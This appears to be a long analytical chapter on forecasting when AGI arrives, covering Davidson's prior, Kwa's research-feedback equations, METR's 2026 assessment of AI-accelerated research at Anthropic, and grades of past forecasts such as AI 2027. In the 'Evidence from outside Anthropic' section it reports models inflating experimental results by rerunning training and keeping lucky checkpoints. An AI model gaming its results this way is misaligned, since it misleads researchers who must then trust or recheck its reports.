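Here 1/m is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of research succeeds. Laplace's rule sets m at 2, which implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. Davidson instead based m on history. Ambitious scientific fields sometimes reach their goals within decades. Physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, and by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb. He therefore wanted at least a 5% chance of success in the first 50 years, which requires a first-trial probability of about 1/1,000 or more. But technologies that transform work and society are rare, and he counts only two good candidates, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. This rarity suggested a first-trial probability of no more than 1/100. His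 central choice was 1/300.

Combining the chances for the next k trials gives

chance of AGI within k trials = k / (N + m + k − 1)

With one trial a year, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020, and there will be 16 more trials by the end of 2036. The chance that at least one of those 16 succeeds is 16/379, or about 4%. A first-trial probability of 1/1,000 lowers this to 1.5%, and one of 1/100 raises it to 9%.

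The same formula describes how big the job might be. With m at 300 and no earlier trials, the chance of finishing within ten trials is about 3%. It reaches 10% after 33 trials, 50% after about 300, and 90% after about 2,700. These figures depend heavily on Davidson's judgement, but when nobody can list the parts of the job, a range this wide reflects the uncertainty better than "ten years" does.

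Effort has also grown quickly. Davidson counts a 4% rise in the number of AI researchers, the usual annual growth for a scientific field, as one trial. His preferred source put growth at 11% a year, or 2.75 trials a year, which doubles the chance of AGI by 2036 to 8%. If a 20% rise in compute counts as one trial instead, the chance is 15%. His overall estimate in the full Open Philanthropy report was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

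Research is not really a series of independent trials, since each year's work builds on the last. Davidson also tried versions in which researchers must reach several goals, sometimes in a fixed order. These versions lowered the chance of success in the first decades but gave similar figures for 2036. The choice of first-trial probability affected the results much more.

In the calendar version, six more years without AGI barely lower the chance of it arriving in the next year, from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. The chance of it arriving by the end of 2036 drops to 2.6%, almost entirely because fewer years remain.

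In the compute version, Davidson's moderate assumption was that spending on computation for the largest systems would reach $1 billion by 2036. Anthropic spent nearly ten times that on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, although that figure covers much more than one model's development. Fivefold annual growth in training compute adds nearly nine trials a year. As a rough illustration, if there were 64 trials up to 2020 and 53 from 2021 to 2026, continued fivefold growth would add 88 more over the next ten years, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 would be about 17%.

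Both versions leave out how capable AI has become. A forecaster can account for this by multiplying the prior odds by the strength of the new evidence, which is how many times more likely that evidence is if AGI is close than if it is not. Patel reported that Erdil put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and that Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. That milestone is close enough to Davidson's for a rough comparison. The table shows how strong the new evidence must be to match each forecast.

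| How trials are counted | Chance from the prior, 2027–2028 | Strength of evidence needed for 20% | Strength needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 0.5% | 46 times | 185 times |
| By compute, at fivefold annual growth | 4.1% | 6 times | 24 times |

Large factors are reasonable here because in 1956 a job that would take thousands of trials was a serious possibility, and in most such cases AI would not be solving Millennium Prize problems after 70 years. The prior therefore adds little to forecasts for the next few years, except as a check on how heavily a forecaster relies on recent evidence. The compute version already includes growth in compute, so a forecaster who uses it should not count that growth again as evidence of progress.

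The evidence also has to be about the right milestone. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes this point about METR's report that AI has sped up research at Anthropic. People who expect late dates often accept that AI will automate AI research, but doubt that this will quickly lead to AI that matches top experts in everything else. They would have expected the speedup too, so the report should barely change their view of how quickly the rest will follow.

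### From years of work to calendar years

Ten years of work need not take ten years. Let W be the time the job would take today's workforce. If the workforce doubles every year, the number of years it takes is

years = log₂(1 + a × W × ln 2) / a

where a is 1 if output grows as fast as the workforce. For ten years of work this gives log₂(7.93), or 3.0 years. People may get in each other's way or run short of computers for experiments, so that four times as many of them do only twice as much. Output then grows with the square root of labour, a is one half, and the job takes 4.3 years.

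| Work at today's pace | Workforce stays the same | Doubles for three years, then stops growing | Doubles every year | Doubles every year, output grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 years | 3.0 years | 3.0 years | 4.3 years |
| 50 years | 50 years | 8.0 years | 5.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 500 years | 500 years | 64 years | 8.4 years | 14.9 years |

If effort keeps doubling and output grows at the same rate, a job five times as big takes only 2.2 years longer. This is an argument for early dates, because a forecaster can be badly wrong about the size of the job and still be nearly right about the date.

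These short completion times depend on the workforce continuing to double. To finish 50 years of work in 5.2 years, the workforce has to grow 36-fold. If output grows only with the square root of the workforce, the same work takes 8.4 years and the workforce has to grow more than 300-fold, so a company that starts with 1,000 researchers would need over 300,000. No company could hire that many, though AI might supply much of the labour. If growth stops after three years, the size of the job matters a great deal again, and 500 years of work takes 64 years.

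We also can't tell from growth in effort how much work general AI requires. Suppose the workforce doubles every year for three years and general AI has not arrived. If output grew in proportion to the workforce, researchers have done ten years of work at the original pace, so the job is bigger than that. They could be almost finished, a fifth of the way through a 50-year job or 2% of the way through a 500-year one. Some doubt about the size of the job would remain even after it was finished. If it took 8.4 years, it could have been 50 years of work if output grew with the square root of the workforce, or 500 years if output grew in proportion.

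Lenat's plan to track how many new entries each article required suggests a better way to find out. Suppose the known problems amount to ten years of work, and each year of work uncovers r years of new problems. The whole job is then

total work = 10 / (1 − r)

If r is zero, the list was complete and the job requires ten years of work. If r is 0.8 it requires 50, and if r is 0.98 it requires 500. If r is 1 or more, the work never ends. Researchers could estimate r by recording which problems they knew about at the start of each year and how much time they then spent on other problems. The estimate would have to be precise, because an r of 0.90 means 100 years of work and an r of 0.95 means 200.

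## What happens when AI does part of the research

No company can double its research staff every year for long, but AI could add labour much faster than hiring can. Better AI would speed up AI research, which would produce still better AI. Forecasters call this the research feedback loop. The basic formula leaves it out, because the forecaster sets a fixed growth rate for effective compute. With the loop, that growth rate depends on how capable AI already is.

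### Kwa's equations

Thomas Kwa's model for METR combines its curve for the automated share of research tasks with two other equations. One gives the amount of research done:

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Dividing by 1 − f reflects the assumption that people move to the tasks AI cannot do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute raise research output. If α is 0.2, doubling labour raises output by only 15%.

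The other equation turns research into better algorithms, where S is their efficiency:

growth rate of S = R / S^β

This has the same form as the earlier model of a compute slowdown, in which β also measured diminishing returns, but that model's only input was compute. In Kwa's model, better algorithms also raise effective compute, which raises f and therefore R, creating a feedback loop.

The table covers one year from Kwa's starting point in January 2026, with each parameter set to the middle of its range (α = 0.21, ζ = 0.69, β = 0.65). Algorithms become five times as efficient over the year.

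| Change over the year | Effect on research output |
|---|---|
| Compute grows 2.6-fold | ×1.93 |
| Human staff doubles | ×1.16 |
| Automated share rises from 37.5% to about 60% | ×1.10 |
| All three together | ×2.45 |
| Needed to keep algorithms improving at the same pace | ×2.85 |

Automation raises research output, but less than growing compute does, and the two together don't quite offset diminishing returns. As a result, by the end of the year algorithms are improving fourfold a year rather than fivefold. That rate would be about 11-fold if β were 0.3, the bottom of Kwa's range, and only 2.2-fold if β were 1, the top.

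Kwa's median date for AI to automate 99% of AI research is late 2032. That date doesn't require an explosion, since algorithmic progress gradually slows in the simulations even as automation rises. The date is most sensitive to β and 1/v, where 1/v measures how slowly extra effective compute turns into automation. Neither moves the date very far alone. A β of 0.9 gives 2034, and 1/v has to exceed 3.6 to push the date into 2036. At 3.6, AI needs 37 times the effective compute to go from automating half of the tasks to automating 73%. The relative importance of labour and compute has surprisingly little effect, because both grow quickly.

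Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. That conclusion is stronger than the model can support. By a wall, Kwa means something like growth in compute and staff slowing around 2030 while researchers find no new architecture and nothing else worth scaling up. Many forecasters already expect compute growth to slow. Kwa also had too little historical data to test the model against.

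### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published better data in November 2026, in an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

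They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

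When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its series exaggerate the acceleration, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's series could be the better guide. The 1.4 figure may be safer for forecasting the whole field, but a forecast of when the first company automates its research depends on the leading company's progress.

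METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, with other factors more important in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues also inferred a figure of about 1.7.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, the finding that matters most for the feedback loop.

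The public evidence alone is weaker. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that released models could be seen as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models make that view much harder to defend. Few people had expected so large an effect. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

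METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might. So if METR is right, AI has roughly doubled the pace of the work while people still direct it. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

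### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, because their labour is only one of the inputs. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers the labour uplift from METR's estimate. Labour uplift is how many times faster people would have to work without AI to match what they now do with it. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

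| Step | Assumption | Required speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | METR's estimate is right, and AI caused most of the acceleration | 2× |
| Algorithms | Training compute grows no faster than before, so algorithms supply all the extra progress | 2.5–3×, which Cotra widens to 2–3× |
| Labour at the start of the acceleration | Labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and only labour has sped up | 4–9× |
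| Labour now | New improvements have become harder to find | About 10× |

For the second row, suppose algorithms normally supply a share s of the growth in effective compute. If physical compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast as usual to double total growth. That is 3 times as fast if s is one half and 2.5 times if s is two thirds. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 because the size of the acceleration and the share of it due to AI are uncertain.

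The third row uses an equation like Kwa's, with equal exponents of one half for labour and compute. Research output therefore grows with the square root of labour, so Cotra squares the speed-up in algorithmic progress to get the labour uplift. This step adds the most to the answer, and the exponent is a simplifying assumption. Kwa (2026) used Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute in a July analysis of Anthropic. With those exponents, a speed-up of 2–3 times requires a labour uplift of 3.5–7.4 instead of 4–9.

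The last step accounts for faster progress using up the easy improvements sooner. Suppose algorithms normally improve threefold a year but have improved 2.5 times as fast for six months. They are now about 2.3 times as efficient as they would have been on the old trend. If β is 0.3, maintaining the faster pace takes 1.28 times as much research output and therefore 1.64 times as much labour. The uplift has to rise from 6.25 (the square of 2.5) to about 10. With β at 0.65, it would have to reach 18.

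Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, but notes that it fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12. That agreement deserves little weight, because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though they had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff have. A labour uplift also has to cover all of an employee's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says an uplift of 4 would be as useful as letting employees work four hours for every hour that passes, whether they are coding, thinking or in meetings, and considers it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even that.

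Kwa's July analysis estimated the uplift from the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, that implies an uplift of about √8, or 2.8. This estimate hardly depends on how easily code and other work substitute for each other. It would be lower if the code were wordier or less useful, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa's final estimate was about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Anthropic's models improved between July and October, and AI also helps with work other than coding, but these would have to account for a fourfold difference.

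METR's result also fits poorly with the February model, in which α is at most 0.35. In that model, AI must do at least 86–96% of research tasks for automation to make algorithms improve 2–3 times as fast. Kwa had put the share at 25–50% in January. Part of the mismatch arises because his L counts additional researchers, while Cotra's uplift measures how much faster existing researchers work, which is worth much more. She doubts that hiring any number of people would have given Anthropic the same acceleration. AI may also be improving the choice of experiments, which the model leaves out, or the true acceleration may be nearer the bottom of METR's range.

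Cotra writes that if the acceleration continues to compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This would require AI's contribution to grow faster than the remaining problems get harder, and a measurement of the past year cannot show that it will.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Epoch AI tested whether models could do a whole research project by giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics chip time to invent a better method of post-training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% without counting how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

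Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Researchers therefore had to check everything, which used up some of the labour that AI is supposed to save. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training still did not fully match it, so thinking of the idea was only part of the difficulty.

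The test sets a high standard, though. Epoch AI chose a human method already known to work, and many human projects with the same budget would also have produced nothing useful. The test also covers only one task. The feedback loop can start well before AI can complete such a project alone, since faster experiments and better code help human researchers too. The result is compatible with METR's finding that AI speeds up research at Anthropic without yet making major contributions by itself. It is stronger evidence against the idea that full automation is only months away.

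### Better AI on the same chips

Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree mostly about what happens once AI can do nearly all of this research. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AI uses them more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AI. Erdil told Patel that the question is whether this cycle continues through many orders of magnitude before it dies out, giving perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He thinks there is too little evidence to be very confident, and puts the chance of such a speedup at 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. He thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to take over all of AI research in 2027, and that progress will then more likely than not accelerate a lot.

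One reason to side with Erdil is that ideas need testing. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, the research organisation Forethought asked AI researchers to imagine having abundant AI labour. Most said the main limit would be the time it takes to run experiments. One said experiments were already queued for compute, so adding a lot more labour would not speed things up enormously.

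The better labour can replace compute, the less serious that limit is. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measures this with σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, like a cook and an oven, and extra labour soon stops helping. If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace compute. The table applies the paper's equation with compute held fixed and equal weight on each input.

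| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 10× the labour | Research output with 1,000× the labour |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| σ = 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| σ = 2 | 4.3× | 266× |

METR's estimate is some evidence against the top row, where research could never go more than twice as fast on the same compute. It is much less useful for distinguishing between the other two rows. At a labour uplift of 10 they differ by about a third, which is well within METR's margin of error, but at 1,000 they differ eightfold. Kokotajlo's forecast depends on what happens at very large uplifts, which nobody has observed.

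Even if labour can replace compute, the loop also has to outrun diminishing returns. Once AI does all the research, the amount of research labour grows with the number of AI researchers the chips can run, which is roughly proportional to C × S. Putting this into Kwa's equations gives

growth rate of S ∝ C^(α + ζ) × S^(α − β)

With the chips held fixed, only the second factor changes. Each improvement makes the next one come faster if α is larger than β, and slower if α is smaller, in which case the feedback loop dies out.

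Forethought argues that the feedback loop probably overcomes diminishing returns. It compared how fast AI software had been improving with how fast the number of human researchers had been growing, and concluded that the software had probably improved faster. If doubling the number of researchers more than doubles efficiency, and AI does the research, then each doubling of efficiency supplies the labour for more than one further doubling. But companies were also rapidly adding compute for experiments over the same years, so some of the improvement attributed to researchers may have come from compute. Forethought itself lists a fixed amount of compute as one of the two main obstacles to this kind of accelerating progress.

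The next table shows how much depends on these exponents, which are all that differ between its rows. Every row assumes that general AI needs a million times more effective compute, and that AI takes over all AI research at the end of 2027. Algorithms are then improving 16-fold a year, which is a threefold yearly rate sped up 2.5 times (3^2.5 ≈ 16).

| Exponents | Chips fixed | Compute grows 1.25× a year | Compute grows 1.5× a year |
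|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, ζ = 0.5, β = 0.3 | Autumn 2029 | Mid-2029 | Spring 2029 |
| α = 0.4, ζ = 0.5, β = 0.4 | Early 2033 | Spring 2031 | Autumn 2030 |
| α = 0.21, ζ = 0.69, β = 0.65 | After 2300 | Mid-2042 | Early 2037 |

In the top row, each doubling of efficiency makes progress 15% faster, and general AI arrives in 2029 even if no chips are added. In the bottom row, which uses the middle of Kwa's ranges, each doubling makes progress 26% slower if no chips are added, so the date depends almost entirely on how fast compute grows. Two forecasters could therefore agree about the state of AI in 2027 and still predict dates for general AI more than a decade apart.

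The size of the remaining gap also matters. If general AI needed only a thousand times more effective compute, the last entry in the bottom row would move from early 2037 to autumn 2031, while the first entry in the top row would hardly move. Forecasters who think the gap is small can therefore give early dates without believing in an explosion. The bottom row may be too pessimistic, because it models better AI only as more researchers. Better AI might also choose better experiments. If that made compute go twice as far, research output in the bottom row would rise by about 60%, as much as with about ten times the labour. The top row may be too optimistic, because it requires its exponents to stay the same while algorithms become a million times as efficient.

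The table is consistent with Erdil's view that, without a strong software loop, progress depends on how quickly companies can add chips and data. It is not his own calculation, though, and his median of 2040 is for full automation, which also depends on when robots are ready.

Future measurements at Anthropic could help settle the disagreement if they separate the effect of AI from the effect of more compute. Cotra reasons that the labour uplift has to keep rising just to hold progress at twice its old pace. If AI gets much better over the next year and the pace stays at about double, diminishing returns are cancelling the gains, as Erdil would expect. If the pace climbs to four times the old rate without faster growth in compute, Kokotajlo's view becomes much more likely.

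## How past forecasts have turned out

Several early dates for human-level AI have passed without it arriving, so many people are skeptical of new forecasts on principle. How much skepticism the record justifies depends on whose forecasts it includes and which of them could have been proven wrong by now.

### Herbert Simon and the other early optimists

The best-known failed forecast is Herbert Simon's. Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". People usually date this to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, but the essay first appeared in 1960, so the twenty years ended in 1980 or 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they have a comparative advantage,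 such as face-to-face services. This is only a partial defense, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines can do all of them, and Simon was still wrong about what machines would be able to do.

The mathematician I. J. Good moved his forecast later over time. In 1962 he guessed that machines would be able to take over the hardest problems of science in 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years away. Moravec similarly moved his date later between 1988 and 1999.

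Other stories about early hype are less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. The 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were much more cautious. Only 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% correctly thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser also mentions that a search for published individual forecasts found only three made between 1971 and 1992, so experts were not constantly promising AI in 20 years.

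A sceptic in the 1960s could find good reasons to doubt AI forecasts by examining the field's methods, without a list of failed forecasts. Muehlhauser finds that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of those methods was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

### Armstrong and Sotala's database

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the study people most often cite against AI forecasts. It drew on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance.

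The dates in the AI predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied often differed by fifty years or more. About a third of the expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage. They had expected this, because forecasters improve by finding out quickly whether they were right, and AI forecasters may wait decades. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy, so they found no support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

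Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, so Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field.

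| Forecaster's field | AI expected in 10–25 years | AI expected in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI research | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI research | 27% | 23% |
| Futurism | 47% | 20% |
| Other | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they clearly differ. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years away survives in every group except the last.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a further clean-up that removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions by the same person, leaving 65 entries. Six predictions made before 1980 all gave unusually early dates. Apart from those, predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. Public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, probably because people with surprising views are keener to publish them. The sample also has little variety. Muehlhauser traces about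 70% of it to the first AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and one series of interviews.

This is weaker support for discounting early dates than it appears. General AI had not arrived by 2012, so the only predictions that could have failed by then were those with earlier dates, however good the forecasters were. A forecast of 2100 can fail before then only if AI arrives much sooner. Predictions that stay twenty years away also don't prove that forecasters are fooling themselves. Someone who gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year has a median forecast of twenty years, and will have the same median ten years later if AI hasn't arrived and the estimate hasn't changed.

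Forecasts in public statements differ from those in surveys, which justifies some discount, perhaps several years, for a date that someone volunteers because it is striking. But this difference is a poor reason to discount forecasters who publish updates on a schedule, whichever way their dates have moved.

### Eighteen months of forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction, underestimating progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Todd judged company leaders slightly too optimistic.

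| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
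| AI solves a maths problem of Millennium Prize standard | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

Todd had been more bullish than most on both benchmarks. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise on a test that AI has barely begun to solve, where going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

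The exercise has limits. Todd describes some of his early figures as a continuation of trends, not formal forecasts. The questions also overlap. One unexpectedly fast trend raised scores, time horizons and revenue together, so a forecaster who misjudged it would be wrong about all three. Eighteen months is too short to show whether the same people would also be too slow when progress disappoints.

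Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate, and others too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of them recruited through an AI newsletter and its social media account. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, forecasting 88% when the best model reached 81%.

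The ranking of forecasting groups may not last either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions and found that superforecasters and subject experts did equally well overall. The questions also covered topics such as climate change and pandemics, so superforecasters' recent difficulty may be specific to AI.

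Todd's verdict on company leaders depends on how he measures their errors. He suggests that anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. That allows a delay of only a year, but it also allows the wait to be three times as long as forecast. If the error grows in proportion to the forecast, "AGI in three years" means three to nine years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, is harsher because it counts a late arrival as a miss. By September it had marked four of the five prominent predictions it had settled as missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. It deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its sample leans towards bold dates.

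The recent record is therefore a reason to be wary of forecast dates from people promoting a product, but not a general reason to move early dates later.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most forecasts because it gave a detailed sequence of events with numbers. Its timeline was faster than its authors' median forecast. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the start of very rapid AI progress had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year, and *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast.

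*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) measured how fast each quantity had moved compared with the AI 2027 scenario, with 100% meaning that reality was on schedule. The overall pace was about 65%, though averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%.

The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85%. Progress in time horizon was either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on which version of the prediction is used. There are two versions because the graph published with the scenario contained an error and did not match the model behind it.

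By August, Lifland and colleagues put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the rise may come from their dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the slow SWE-bench result. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Other predictions missed: public concern about AI had not grown, according to one survey, and China did not seem to have merged its AI projects into a national effort.

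In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication, and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Dividing the time from publication to each milestone by the measured pace gives new dates.

| Pace compared with the scenario | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | Early 2027 | Spring 2028 |
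| 75% | Mid-2027 | End of 2028 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |

Kokotajlo's 2025 median fits this record quite well. If he meant mid-2028 and the scenario was set in mid-2027, progress at about 70% of the scenario's pace would match his median.

But an average pace can obscure the most important measure. In August, AI's speed-up of AI research was much further behind schedule than the other measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its 2025 level. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Since the research feedback loop depends on this quantity, an average of revenue, benchmark scores and company valuations could not have given much warning.

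### How the same forecasters changed their dates

The AI Futures Project has changed its published dates several times, and headlines have often confused what those dates referred to. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, it complains that newspapers compared the most likely year in its 2025 forecast with a median from its new model, which made the change look bigger than it was. In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

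| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The changes are larger over a longer period. Kokotajlo's statements imply that in 2018 his median forecast for AGI was around 2070. Lifland's median in 2021 was about 2060. Kokotajlo's had fallen to 2027 by the end of 2022, and in 2025 both forecasters moved their medians later.

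In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier because coding agents had improved faster than it expected. By August the medians had moved earlier again, but the ranges remained wide. Lifland and colleagues put the 10th and 90th percentiles for the Automated Coder at January 2027 and April 2030 for Kokotajlo, and at June 2027 and October 2070 for Lifland. Since August, the forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Only some of the team had assumed this before, so the earlier dates are not strictly comparable.

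The Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, so the team's November forecast implies that Lifland's median for the Automated Coder had moved by at least about two years in under three months.

### Fragile models or responsive forecasters

A forecaster who uses evidence well should change dates in response to surprises and should be unable to predict the direction of the next change, because anyone who expects to move to an earlier date next month should move now. The project does fairly well by this standard, since its dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. The November forecast also fell within the August ranges. Lifland had already given the Automated Coder at least a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so he had not ruled out what he later came to expect.

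Mowshowitz is less impressed with people who changed their forecast dates after METR's report. He thinks many of them should have done so months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress, and that others are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

The model itself comes out worse than the forecasters, because even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's report implied. Suppose someone was 80% sure that the model was sound, and thought that if it was not, an acceleration this large had a 30% chance. After seeing it, they should be only about 35% sure:

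0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.35

An unlikely result is also a reason to doubt the measurement. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3 times, which would challenge the model much less. A forecaster who checks ten unrelated predictions also has about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one result as unlikely as 4%. But the pace of progress is central to this model, so a miss there matters more than a miss on public opinion.

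Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion. They also reused the model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, and got a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. If the model's structure is wrong, filtering its simulations does not correct it. Their simpler extrapolations partly avoid this problem but use less evidence about how research speeds up.

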